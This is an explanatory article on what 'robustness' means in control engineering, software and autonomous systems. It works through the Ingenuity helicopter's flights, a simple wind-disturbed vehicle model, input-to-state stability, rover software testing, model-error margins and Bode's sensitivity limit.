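# Meanings of robustness in autonomous systems, including recovery from component failure

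## What a claim of robustness has to specify

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its job when conditions depart from normal. Control engineers, computer scientists, network theorists and biologists all use the word, and lawmakers have begun to use it too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk to be robust. These groups do not all mean the same property, and a machine can have one of these properties without having another.

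One example is Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars from 2021 to January 2024. Its software estimated its position by adding up readings of acceleration and rotation. Small errors accumulate in such a sum, so the software corrected it using 30 pictures of the ground per second, comparing each with a prediction of what the camera should show at that moment. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* reports that about 54 seconds into the sixth flight, a glitch lost one picture and gave every later picture the wrong timestamp. From then on, the software was correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, but landed safely within about 5 metres of the intended spot. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, partly credits the "stability margin", the amount of error, including timing error, that the control system was designed to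 tolerate without becoming unstable. The designers had also made the software ignore the camera during the last part of the descent to keep its estimates smooth, and this stopped the swinging before touchdown.

Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was planned as a climb to 12 metres, a hover and a descent. Engineers had designed the helicopter's visual navigation for flat, pebbly ground, and around 20 seconds after takeoff the software could no longer find enough features in the sand to track. In the most likely scenario, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), no part broke until the helicopter came down on the slope of a sand ripple with too much sideways speed, which snapped all four rotor blades. SpaceNews reported that Grip named the bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

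Ingenuity's navigation system coped with badly wrong timing but not with smooth sand. The question of whether Ingenuity was robust therefore has no answer unless it specifies which conditions the helicopter had to be robust to.

### Naming the feature and the perturbation

In *Stable or Robust? What's the Difference?* (2003), Erica Jen of the Santa Fe Institute argued that neither word means anything until the speaker names the feature that persists and the perturbation, or departure from normal conditions, that it persists against. In mathematics, a state is stable if the system stays near it or returns to it after a small push. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is stable against a nudge, for example, but we can't infer from that what happens if the bowl cracks. Jen did see a difference in how people use the two words. Stability theory mostly handles small changes to a system's state or to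 the numbers that describe it. People tend to use "robust" when the feature is hard to quantify, or when the change affects the system's own parts, the connections between them, or basic assumptions about its surroundings.

In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) gave a similar formula. A [property] of a [system] is robust if it is [invariant], meaning unchanged, under a [set of perturbations]. The engineer fills in the bracketed terms. A property is fragile if it is not invariant, and a claim of fragility requires the same four terms. The property usually concerns the system's purpose, so an engineer cannot identify it from the system's structure alone. Alderson and Doyle also expect robustness and fragility to occur together. For instance, a system that runs on minimal resources may be efficient because it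 has no spare parts, and therefore fragile when a part fails.

Strict invariance is rare, though. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, point out that system properties almost always change somewhat under a perturbation, and they replace "invariant" with "insensitive". That makes the degree of change something the claim has to state. Time needs stating too, both how long the perturbation lasts and how long the feature has to hold. The two flights fill in the form like this:

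| Part of the claim | Flight 6 | Flight 72 |
|---|---|---|
| System | the helicopter in flight | the helicopter in flight |
| Feature to preserve | a safe landing near the target | a safe landing |
| Perturbation | one lost picture, then wrong times on all later ones | sand with too few visible features, perhaps on a slope |
| Degree | preserved, to within about 5 m | not preserved |
| Duration | from the 54th second to the end of the flight | from about the 20th second to touchdown, 12 seconds at most |

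Changing the entry in one row can reverse the verdict. If the feature had been a level platform for taking photographs, Flight 6 would clearly have failed, because its tilts exceeded 20 degrees.

A claim of robustness should also specify the measure used. Schwarze and colleagues list several, including the average loss of performance over a set of perturbations, the worst loss, and the probability that the loss stays small. Two people who each report "robustness" may have used different measures, and a system may do well on average but terribly in the worst case.

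A claim of robustness has to specify how long it applies, which is the detail people most easily leave out. NASA built the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five flights in 30 days, and its limited ability to track the ground was more than sufficient for the first five. It eventually made 72 flights over almost three years, and the ground under it changed. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that evidence of software's robustness can go out of date once the data, the model or the conditions of use have changed.

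Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system, model or component will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated criteria. In one of their examples, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when random noise of a given severity degrades the test images. Passing that test would provide no evidence that the classifier can handle fog, blur or a change of lighting, each of which needs its own test.

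When researchers don't specify the system, property, change and measure they mean, their findings can look contradictory. Schwarze and colleagues cite one study that found food webs, which are networks of which species eats which, more robust to the loss of species when they had denser connections. Another study found that networks of species that benefit each other were more robust when they had sparser connections. These are different systems, so both results can be right. Schwarze and colleagues give "Are bacteria robust?" as an example of a question that nobody can answer as it stands, because it doesn't specify a species, a property (such as growth or movement), a change in the environment or a measure.

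Standards and laws can be vague about robustness too. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, report that an international standard on neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no machine could do if the phrase is read literally. They criticise the standard for being highly generic and giving only an overview of assessment methods. Article 15 of the AI Act, as they summarise it, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but sets no measures or thresholds. A company that has to show compliance can't tell from this what to test. They propose asking two questions, robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. The first is harder to answer than it seems, because "performance" means different things for different systems. A filter that picks out harmless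 videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many acceptable videos. The operator of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms in order to miss few thieves. A perturbation could leave one kind of performance intact while ruining the other.

### Autonomous systems, services and components

An autonomous system selects and carries out its own actions for some period without a human directing each one. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity was autonomous in flight, although people on Earth chose where it should go. They could not have steered it out of trouble. Signals between Earth and Mars take at least 5 minutes, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025), and Flight 72 lasted about half a minute.

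Other definitions of autonomy include robustness. The control theorist Panos Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), holds that a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties. It has to reach all the goals under all the uncertainties, without outside intervention and over a significant stretch of time. An airport train on fixed rails faces few uncertainties, while a car in city traffic faces many. Antsaklis expresses the level of autonomy as performance multiplied by robustness. *An Introduction to Autonomous Control Systems*, an earlier paper by Antsaklis, Passino and Wang, requires such a system to compensate for its own failures without external help. Under these definitions, a fragile autonomous system is close to a contradiction in terms. The weaker definition is more useful for asking what robustness is, because it leaves open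 whether a given autonomous system has any.

NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It distinguishes autonomy from automation, which is often a building block of it, and from artificial intelligence, which may supply methods for it. It also counts people and procedures as possible parts of a system, so a claim of robustness has to specify whether the system includes them.

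In 2022, the Ingenuity helicopter's inclinometer failed. This sensor measured the direction of gravity before takeoff, which the navigation software used to work out how the helicopter was tilted. Another sensor on board could do the same job a little less accurately, but using it required a software patch that intercepted the bad readings from the failed sensor and replaced them with substitutes. The team had written the patch before the helicopter reached Mars, according to NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*, but they still had to send it from Earth. Whether the system could recover from the failure therefore depends on whether "the system" includes the team, since the helicopter could not have recovered alone even though it carried the spare sensor.

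The vocabulary for parts and failures comes mostly from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another system. Service is correct when it does what the system is meant to do. A component is a part of the system, in hardware or software, that delivers a service to other parts. Each component is itself a system with its own components, down to the level where an engineer chooses to stop. How the paper classifies a repair also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A repair that involves an outside agent is maintenance, but the same repair counts as fault tolerance in the larger system that includes the people who make it.

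### A vehicle that holds its position against wind

Real machines are too complicated for comparing definitions exactly, so it helps to have a very simple one. A vehicle has to stay at one marked point on a straight line while wind pushes it along the line. Two equations describe it:

dx/dt = u + d

u = −kx

- x is the offset, the vehicle's distance from the marked point in metres, counted as positive on the downwind side.
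- dx/dt is the rate at which the offset changes, in metres per second.
- u is the velocity that the controller commands. The controller is the program that decides how the vehicle should move.
- d is the speed at which the wind alone would carry the vehicle, here 0.1 m/s.
- k is the gain, a positive number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an offset. If k is 1 per second, an offset of 0.2 m produces a command of 0.2 m/s.

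The minus sign makes the command point back towards the mark. An offset of 1 m or more, on either side, is unacceptable.

The vehicle has three components that matter: a sensor that measures x, a computer that runs the controller, and a motor that produces the commanded velocity. The model is crude because, unlike any real vehicle that flies or floats, this one has no inertia and its motor responds instantly.

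A complete robustness claim might be that, with all components working, the offset stays below 1 m for an hour in any steady wind that pushes the vehicle at up to 0.1 m/s. Without the hour, the claim loses most of its content, because even a vehicle with a dead computer keeps its offset below 1 m briefly. With no controller, u is zero and the strongest such wind carries the vehicle 0.1 m every second, so a vehicle that starts at the mark takes 10 seconds to reach the limit.

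### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues treat "fault", "error" and "failure" as separate steps in a chain, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

Suppose the wiring of the position sensor has a crack. The crack is a fault, and it is dormant while the wires still touch and the readings are unaffected. Then the vehicle shakes, the crack opens, and the value inside the sensor sticks at zero although the vehicle is 0.3 m from its mark. This wrong value is an error. When the sensor sends the zero to the computer, the sensor has failed, because its service is to give the computer a correct reading.

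The vehicle has not failed at this point, because its service is to stay within 1 m of the mark and it is still doing so. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the sensor's failure is a fault in the vehicle, and the chain starts again one level up. The computer now holds a wrong value of x, which is an error in the vehicle. It multiplies zero by k and commands no motion, so the wind pushes the vehicle across the remaining 0.7 m in 7 seconds, and the vehicle fails. If the vehicle is one of several that keep a radio relay running, its failure is a fault in the relay network.

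The chain can also stop before the vehicle fails. If the wind drops after 3 seconds, the vehicle sits at 0.6 m with a wrong value in its computer but no failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the service, sometimes because designers added redundancy to stop them and sometimes by luck. For example, on Ingenuity's Flight 6, the part of the system that delivered the pictures failed when it attached wrong times to them. This put errors into the estimates of position and speed, but the helicopter still landed safely.

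Flight 72 is harder to describe because nothing had broken. Avižienis and colleagues allow for faults outside the system, but hold that an external fault does harm only where it meets a vulnerability, an internal fault that was already there. The smooth sand could therefore be called the external fault and the limited tracking ability the vulnerability. Even if the tracking met its specification, which was for pebbly, flat ground, the service still failed, because Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is meant to do. If the written specification described that badly, the fault lies in the specification. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the cause was, and people may reasonably disagree.

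### The senses of the word

For the vehicle on its line, "robust" could mean any of the following, though writers disagree on whether the word covers failures of a system's own components.

- Tolerance of disturbances and bad inputs means that the offset stays below 1 m although the wind pushes the vehicle or a garbled position reading reaches the controller.
- Insensitivity to model error means that the offset stays below 1 m although the real vehicle differs from the description its designers worked from; in the mathematical version, which *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) states, a property holds for all parameter values within a specified set.
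- Recovery from hardware component failure means that the sensor or the motor stops working and the vehicle detects the resulting error and returns to a state from which it can hold its position again.
- Recovery from software component failure means the same when the program that computes u crashes, hangs or produces wrong commands.
- Graceful degradation means that the vehicle loses accuracy or gives up some functions, gradually or by plan, where it would otherwise have lost control altogether.

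## Tolerance of disturbances and bad inputs

*Towards Robust Cyber-Physical Systems* sets out two conditions for tolerating disturbances in control engineering. A disturbance of limited size must have only a limited effect, and normal behaviour must return once the disturbance stops. Software engineers usually ask whether a program still works when it receives invalid inputs. An autonomous machine needs both properties, because wind can push on its body and its programs can receive invalid messages.

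### The bound in one formula

Control theorists make the two conditions exact with a property called input-to-state stability. Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989, and engineers still design with it, for example in *Virtual Resistance-Based Control for Grid-Connected Inverters using Persidskii Systems Approach* (2025). According to *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024), it is now the dominant notion of stability in nonlinear control theory. A system has the property if, for every starting state and every disturbance,

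|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D)

- |x(t)| is the system's distance from the desired state at time t, and |x(0)| is its distance at the start.
- D is the greatest strength that the disturbance ever reaches.
- β is a function that grows with the starting distance and shrinks to zero as time passes.
- γ is a function that is zero when D is zero and grows with D.

In words, the effect of the starting position wears off, and what remains is an offset no larger than the strongest disturbance allows.

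For the vehicle on its line, putting the controller's command into the equation of motion gives dx/dt = −kx + d. In a steady wind, the vehicle drifts until its command cancels the wind, which happens at an offset of d/k. With a wind of 0.1 m/s, the offset is 0.05 m if the gain k is 2 per second and 0.01 m if k is 10. *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (Sontag, 2021) gives a general formula for linear systems, which here yields |x(0)|e^(−kt) for the β term and D/k for the γ term. A vehicle with k = 2 that starts on its mark therefore stays within 0.05 m of it however the wind varies, as long as the wind never pushes it at more than 0.1 m/s.

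If we measure time from the moment the wind drops, D is zero and only the β term is left. An offset of 0.05 m then shrinks to 0.007 m within a second.

Input-to-state stability doesn't guarantee that the bound is small enough to be useful. A vehicle with a gain of 0.05 per second is also input-to-state stable, but its steady offset is 2 m, twice the acceptable limit. *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) distinguishes reliability from adaptability. If a gust hits a drone, the drone's program is reliable if the drone moves only slightly off its path, and adaptable if the drone returns to its path within a given time, however far the gust pushed it. The low-gain vehicle is not reliable. It might count as adaptable if its users can wait long enough, since its offset halves about every 14 seconds after the wind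 drops.

Some controllers that work perfectly without disturbances have no such bound. Sontag's example is a system that obeys dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d. Without a disturbance, x shrinks quickly to zero. With a constant disturbance of 1, the squared term makes x go from zero to infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Even a disturbance that fades away can make x grow without limit if it fades slowly enough. The equation comes from a common design method in which the controller cancels the nonlinear part of the system and leaves a simple linear one. Adding the term −x to the controller fixes the problem, because the equation then contains −x³, which outweighs the disturbance term when x is large. Sontag proved that a fix of this kind exists for a broad class of systems whenever some controller can stabilise them without disturbances, although the proof covers only disturbances that add to the controller's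 command.

A linear system tolerates disturbances if it is stable without them. According to a theorem in *Stability and stabilization*, a nonlinear system needs both this stability and some γ(D) that limits its offset in the long run, wherever it starts.

### Distance between software states

This formula is hard to apply to software. A vehicle 0.05 m from its mark is nearly in the right place, but it isn't obvious what "nearly right" means when a program's state is a mode, a message or a position in a list. *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis* (Majumdar, Render and Tabuada, 2011) therefore requires the designer to choose how to measure the distance between states. In one of its examples, the distance is the number of bits in which two states differ, which suits a circuit whose bits occasionally flip.

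A distance like this may have little to do with consequences, though. Suppose the vehicle's computer stores its speed command as an eight-bit number of centimetres per second. Flipping the lowest bit changes the command by 1 cm/s and flipping the highest changes it by 128 cm/s, yet both wrong commands are one bit away from the right one.

Once the designer has chosen a distance, Majumdar and colleagues can compute a controller that guarantees that if disturbances push the program off course by no more than a given amount at each step, it still ends up within a fixed multiple of that amount from its goal. Standard methods can produce a controller with which the program always reaches its goal when undisturbed but can end up in any state after a small disturbance.

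Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat systems that mix software with physical processes, and they replace the distance between states with two costs. The input cost I measures how severe the disturbance is at each step, and it is zero when there is none. The output cost O measures how far the system's behaviour is from what the designer wants. Lost messages and software errors can count as disturbances, just like wind or sensor noise. A system is input-output dynamically stable if, at every step t,

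O(t) ≤ the largest value of μ(γ(I(s)), t − s) over all steps s up to t

Here γ converts the severity of the disturbance at step s into the most harm it can do, and μ reduces that harm as t − s, the number of steps since then, grows. The system's current misbehaviour is therefore at most the largest harm remaining from any single disturbance so far, so limited disturbances have limited effects, and the effects of a single disturbance die out.

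Their worked example is a robot that should move around a loop of eight points, each one unit from the next, while its commands arrive over an unreliable wireless link. When the link loses a message, the robot receives a command of zero. Rungger and Tabuada set the input cost at 1 for a lost message, plus the size of any noise in the sensors or motors. The output cost is the robot's distance from the point where it should be. They designed a controller on a simplified model with a finite number of states and then converted it into a controller for the robot itself. The resulting bound on the robot's error is the sum of three parts:

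- up to 1.4 units for a lost message, which falls to zero one step later
- a multiple of the noise that fades with time, for instance ten times the noise, shrinking by a tenth at every step
- a constant 0.25 units, which is the price of designing on the simplified model.

The bound assumes that the link never loses two messages in a row. It also depends on the costs the designer picks. If the designer assigned an output cost of zero to every behaviour, the system would be perfectly robust by this definition but might be useless.

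In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) think the control engineers' notion is a poor fit for the discrete behaviour of software. They define a program's robustness as the largest set of deviations in its environment under which a stated property still holds. This definition requires no distances or costs, and it lets an engineer compare two designs by listing the deviations that only one of them can withstand. However, it doesn't measure how severe the effects are when a deviation falls outside the set.

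### Invalid and mistimed inputs

A false sensor reading affects the vehicle differently from wind. Suppose the vehicle is close to its mark, but for a tenth of a second the computer receives a reading of 3 m. With k = 2, the computer commands 6 m/s to correct the apparent error, and the vehicle moves 0.6 m. With k = 10, it moves 3 m.

| Gain k (per second) | Steady offset in a wind of 0.1 m/s | Movement caused by the false reading |
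|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 m | 0.015 m |
| 2 | 0.05 m | 0.6 m |
| 10 | 0.01 m | 3 m |

The vehicle least affected by wind is the most affected by the false reading, and only the middle one stays within 1 m of its mark in both cases. A high gain also makes a vehicle less tolerant of delays that the designers left out of their model. The designers could lower the gain, or they could have the program reject the false reading, since the vehicle can't have moved 3 m in a tenth of a second.

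When software engineers test robustness, they usually test this kind of protection. They often start from a 1990 glossary from the engineering association IEEE, which defines robustness as how well a system or component works when its inputs are invalid or its surroundings put it under stress. Powell, Arlat and colleagues point out in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems* that an input can be invalid in its value or in its timing. A number outside the permitted range is invalid in value. A command to fire a satellite's thrusters may have a valid value but be invalid in timing if it arrives while the camera lens is unprotected.

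Most robustness tests have concerned the values of inputs. Powell and colleagues describe a benchmark that corrupted the parameters of requests to six versions of Windows and four of Linux, then recorded whether each system returned an error code, crashed, hung or gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Powell and colleagues instead tested the timing of requests to the low-level control software of Dala, an experimental rover at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. This software receives requests from the planning software above it and has to enforce 21 safety rules, for example by refusing to start an activity before the relevant module has been set up. The researchers wrote one valid script for an exploration mission, in which the rover drives to several places, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. They then made 300 variants by deleting, inserting or reordering requests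 at random. The software that executes the scripts rejected seven as obviously faulty. The researchers ran the other 293 on three versions of the control software, with a simulated robot because a real one might have behaved dangerously. A program then checked the logs for broken rules.

| Version of the control software | Runs without a hang or a wrong decision | Correct interventions when a rule required one |
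|---|---|---|
| GenoM, the established version | 74.1% | 93.1% |
| BIP-A, an early version built with a formal design framework | 72.7% | 96.3% |
| BIP-B, a later version with corrections | 95.9% | 99.7% |

Whether BIP-A or GenoM is more robust depends on the measure. BIP-A made the right intervention more often, but it had slightly fewer clean runs, partly because it hung in 42 runs. The tests also showed that BIP-A's developers had accidentally left out the component that should have enforced one family of rules.

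BIP-B had 12 failed runs. One hung because of a defect in the code generator, so the software did not faithfully implement the model that its developers had formally proved correct. The other 11 were probably false alarms. The researchers could see only the requests and replies, which are logged slightly before or after the events inside the software, so nearly simultaneous events can appear in the wrong order. The same effect could also hide real violations.

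These percentages cover only the safety rules. The researchers didn't score whether the rover completed its mission, since a randomly altered script may not describe a sensible mission. They did count unnecessary interventions as errors, because software that refused every request could otherwise have satisfied many of the rules.

A test of one module can turn up a defect that no input to the whole machine could ever trigger. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, describe a method, developed mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, for finding out which defects matter. They demonstrated it on the Husky, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath Robotics:

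1. They replayed recorded messages to a single module, replacing some values with exceptional ones. Typical choices are −1 and "not a number", the value that a computer produces for an undefined calculation. One altered recording crashed the module.
2. They reduced that recording from a few thousand messages to the single one that caused the crash, and worked out a rule. The module crashed whenever the product of two numbers in a map update was negative or very large.
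3. They varied the inputs to the whole robot to see which ones affected those two numbers. The robot's velocity and its goal point both did.
4. They used an optimisation algorithm to search for outside inputs that would satisfy the rule. It found that goal points in a narrow strip near the bottom of the map crashed the module.

Most of these goal points were valid, so a tester working from a list of exceptional values would not have tried them. A tester choosing goal points at random would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip. But the crash could not have happened on an ordinary Husky, because its software ignores the map updates that caused it. The researchers changed the code to use them. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the method can trace a hidden defect to an outside input, but not that the robot had a dangerous one.

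Katz and colleagues report that in the same team's earlier tests of autonomy software, changing one field, or a few fields in a single message, was enough to trigger many of the bugs.

### Past the bound, and inputs that look valid

A bound covers disturbances up to a stated size, and what happens slightly above that size depends on the system. For the idealised vehicle with k = 2, increasing the wind from 0.1 to 0.11 m/s only increases the offset from 0.05 to 0.055 m. If the motor can't go faster than 0.1 m/s, the vehicle still holds its position 0.05 m from the mark in a wind of 0.1 m/s. But in a wind of 0.11 m/s it drifts another 0.01 m from the mark every second, whatever its gain, and crosses the 1 m limit after about a minute and a half. A test at 0.1 m/s would not reveal this.

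Tabuada notes in *A Science of CPS Robustness* that software specifications typically take the form "if the environment behaves like this, the program will do that". In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever its first half is false, so after even the slightest violation of the assumption, the program may do anything and still meet its specification. Tabuada wants specifications in which a small violation of the assumption permits only a small violation of the guarantee.

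Many disturbances have no known maximum. Engineers often model them with a normal distribution, in which large values are rare but have no upper limit. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, show that a system exposed to such noise will eventually exceed any bound on its state. At each step there is some small probability ε of a disturbance large enough to push the system past the bound, so the probability of staying within it for K steps is at most (1 − ε)^K, which falls towards zero as K grows. If ε is one in a million and there are ten steps a second, that probability is at most about 96% for an hour and 42% for a day.

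A weaker guarantee than a worst-case bound is one that holds with a chosen probability over a chosen number of steps. In simulations of a two-legged robot on uneven ground, it gave useful assurances for a wider range of step heights than the worst-case bound did. However, the engineer has to know the distribution of the disturbances, and there is little data on rare events. The method also assumes that disturbances at successive steps are independent, which is doubtful for wind because gusts tend to cluster.

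Valid inputs can also cause harm. Zhang and colleagues model a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, which gave several patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. The machine's X-ray beam has roughly 100 times the current of its electron beam and is safe only when a metal spreader is in its path. Suppose the operator selects X-rays by mistake, goes back, selects the electron beam, confirms and fires. Each key press is valid, but if the operator is quick, the machine may still be switching modes, and it then fires the X-ray beam with the spreader out of the way. Zhang and colleagues fix this in the model by disabling the fire key until the switch is complete.

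For the vehicle, the equivalent is a position sensor that always reads 1 m too low. Its readings arrive on time, stay within the normal range and change smoothly. With k = 2 and a wind of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle settles 1.05 m from its mark, outside the acceptable limit, while the computer registers an offset of only 0.05 m. Input-to-state stability still holds, because a sensor error of limited size causes an offset of limited size. But a constant sensor error shifts the vehicle by its full amount, whatever the value of k. This fault is harder to notice than a dead sensor. Images with wrong timestamps misled Ingenuity's software in a similar way on its sixth flight.

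## Insensitivity to model error

Engineers design a controller for a model of the machine, and the real machine always differs from the model. For example, the equations for the vehicle on its line leave out inertia and the delay before each position reading reaches the computer. Errors like these change how the machine responds to its own commands, so they can make a stable linear system unstable, whereas a wind of limited strength can't.

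A controller is robust to model error if a stated property holds for every system in a stated set around the model. The set might contain every vehicle that matches the model except for a delay of up to half a second. Robust stability means that every vehicle in the set settles back to its mark once disturbances stop. Robust performance is harder to achieve because it also requires the offset from the mark to stay within a limit.

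### A delay that the model leaves out

Suppose that each position reading reaches the computer τ seconds late. Without wind, the vehicle then obeys

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

and it is stable only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. To see where this limit comes from, imagine the vehicle swinging around its mark so that its offset is sin(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second. This offset changes at the rate ω cos(ωt). If the readings are exactly a quarter of a swing old, so that ωτ = π/2, the command works out as k cos(ωt). The two match when ω = k. The swing then continues forever at the same size, and a longer delay makes it grow.

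With a gain of 2 per second, the vehicle tolerates delays of up to 0.785 s. With a gain of 10 it tolerates only 0.157 s, although it holds its position five times more closely in a steady wind. If the real delay is 0.2 s, a 1 cm swing dies out at the lower gain but grows past the 1 m limit in a little over five seconds at the higher gain.

Engineers usually express such tolerances as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the response can change before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the system can tolerate, measured in degrees of a cycle. Two designs with the same phase margin can tolerate very different delays. Both vehicles have a phase margin of 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle, but the low-gain vehicle's cycle lasts five times longer, so it tolerates five times the delay.

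### Sensitivity and the condition for stability

Any disturbance can be described as a mixture of sine waves, so engineers ask how the system responds at each frequency. Two quantities matter most:

- The sensitivity S compares the offset that a disturbance causes with feedback to the offset it would cause without feedback. If the size of S is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback removes 90% of the effect.
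- The complementary sensitivity T measures how strongly a sensor error at that frequency turns into real movement.

If L is the combined response of the controller and the model, then S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L), so S + T = 1.

For the vehicle without a delay, the size of S is ω/√(ω² + k²) and the size of T is k/√(ω² + k²). With k = 2 and a wind that rises and falls about once every 31 seconds (a frequency of 0.2 radians per second), the size of S is 0.1, so feedback removes most of the wind's effect, and the size of T is 0.995. At 20 radians per second, about three cycles per second, the two values are swapped. The sizes of S and T can add up to more than 1 because S and T are complex numbers, which describe timing as well as size. At 2 radians per second, for example, each has a size of 0.71.

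Now let W be a bound on the relative model error at each frequency. If W is 0.3, the real machine's response differs from the model's by at most 30%. Provided that the controller stabilises the model, it stabilises every system in this set if and only if

|W T| < 1 at every frequency.

A signal travels repeatedly around the feedback loop, and on each pass the part caused by model error is multiplied by at most |W T|. If |W T| is below 1 at every frequency, that part dies out. If it reaches 1 at some frequency, the set of possible systems contains at least one in which that part does not die out.

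The relative error caused by a delay of τ is never more than ωτ, so ωτ can serve as W. For the vehicle, |W T| then stays below kτ, and the condition guarantees stability for delays of up to 0.5 s when k = 2 and 0.1 s when k = 10. Both figures are about a third below the true limits. The condition is conservative because W limits only the size of the error, so the set also includes systems whose errors are as large as the delay's but have a more destabilizing phase. A W that follows the delay's actual error more closely raises the guarantee for k = 2 to about 0.74 s, slightly below the true limit of 0.785 s.

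This condition shows why resisting disturbances competes with tolerating model error. Suppressing a disturbance requires a small S, which forces T close to 1, so the model's error at that frequency must be less than about 100%. Where the error could be much larger, T must be small. S is then close to 1, and feedback barely reduces disturbances.

Designers usually handle this by making S small at low frequencies, where models tend to be accurate, and T small at high ones. Raising k moves the boundary between the two ranges upwards, so the vehicle resists faster gusts but relies on its model at frequencies where a short delay matters more.

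Robust performance requires a stricter condition, |W₁S| + |W T| < 1, where W₁ sets how strongly the controller must suppress disturbances. Because |S| + |T| is always at least 1, no controller can meet this condition if |W₁| and |W| are both at least 1 at the same frequency.

### Optimal controllers without margins

By the 1970s, engineers had a standard method for computing an optimal controller, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer specifies how strong the noise is and how heavily to penalize deviations and control effort, and the method returns the controller with the lowest expected penalty. One part of this controller estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and the other turns the estimate into commands. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, it has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees and a guaranteed gain margin of a factor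 of two. Engineers did not yet know what guarantee remained when the controller had to rely on estimates.

John Doyle showed in 1978 that there is none. His counterexample is a system with only two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the actual strength of the actuator divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 means the model is right. The system can be stable only if

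m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on deviations, and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances. Since d and f are both more than 4, an actuator more than 6.25% stronger than modeled always makes the system unstable. If q and σ are both 1,000, the limit is about 0.09%.

Engineers had often increased q or σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive, but in this example it makes the design more sensitive. The counterexample shows that optimality alone guarantees no margin, though not that LQG controllers are usually this delicate. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the estimator as if the system had extra noise, which restores the margins in many systems.

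Engineers next developed methods that included model error in the design problem itself. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) used examples from the literature to show that tiny changes to the coefficients of the resulting controllers could make the system unstable. Such changes can happen when a computer rounds numbers or somebody adjusts the controller by hand. The stability condition covers errors in the model of the machine but not in the controller, so a controller can meet it with room to spare and still be fragile in this way.

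In a published exchange about the finding, Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*, Makila objected that the problem was well known, that a different optimisation criterion or implementation would fix it, and that the examples were badly chosen. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited* (2007), recalculated the examples and found that much of the alarm came from the way fragility was measured. In the most extreme case, a controller for a magnetic suspension, the original measure implied that the coefficients could change by only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³%. But that measure compared the overall size of the change with the overall size of all the coefficients together. The largest coefficient was nearly 10¹⁸, while the change that caused the instability was almost entirely an 80% reduction in a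 coefficient of about 1,468. When Moreira and Basilio instead let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the system tolerated 6.58%.

Another example remained fragile by their measure. Its designers had maximised how far the gain could rise before the system became unstable, but the resulting system became unstable if the gain fell by 0.08%. Even after other researchers corrected an error in the controller, it tolerated changes of only 0.14% in its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio attribute this fragility to the design criterion, because increasing the tolerance to a rise in gain reduced the tolerance to a fall. When they minimised the peak size of S instead, they obtained a simpler controller that tolerated changes of 14.2%.

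Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that a controller can be optimal by a robustness criterion and still be useless in practice, since an optimiser improves only what its criterion measures. But their examples don't show that robust design methods generally produce such controllers.

### Bode's limit on feedback

No choice of criterion gets around a result that Hendrik Bode derived for feedback systems. For a stable system, it is

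∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles), over all frequencies from 0 to infinity

An unstable pole describes how fast the machine diverges without control. A pole at +6 per second, for example, means a small deviation doubles about every 0.12 s. If neither the machine nor the controller has such a pole, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm of |S| is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces the effect of disturbances and positive where feedback increases it. Any improvement at some frequencies therefore comes with at least as much deterioration at others, and more if the machine is unstable.

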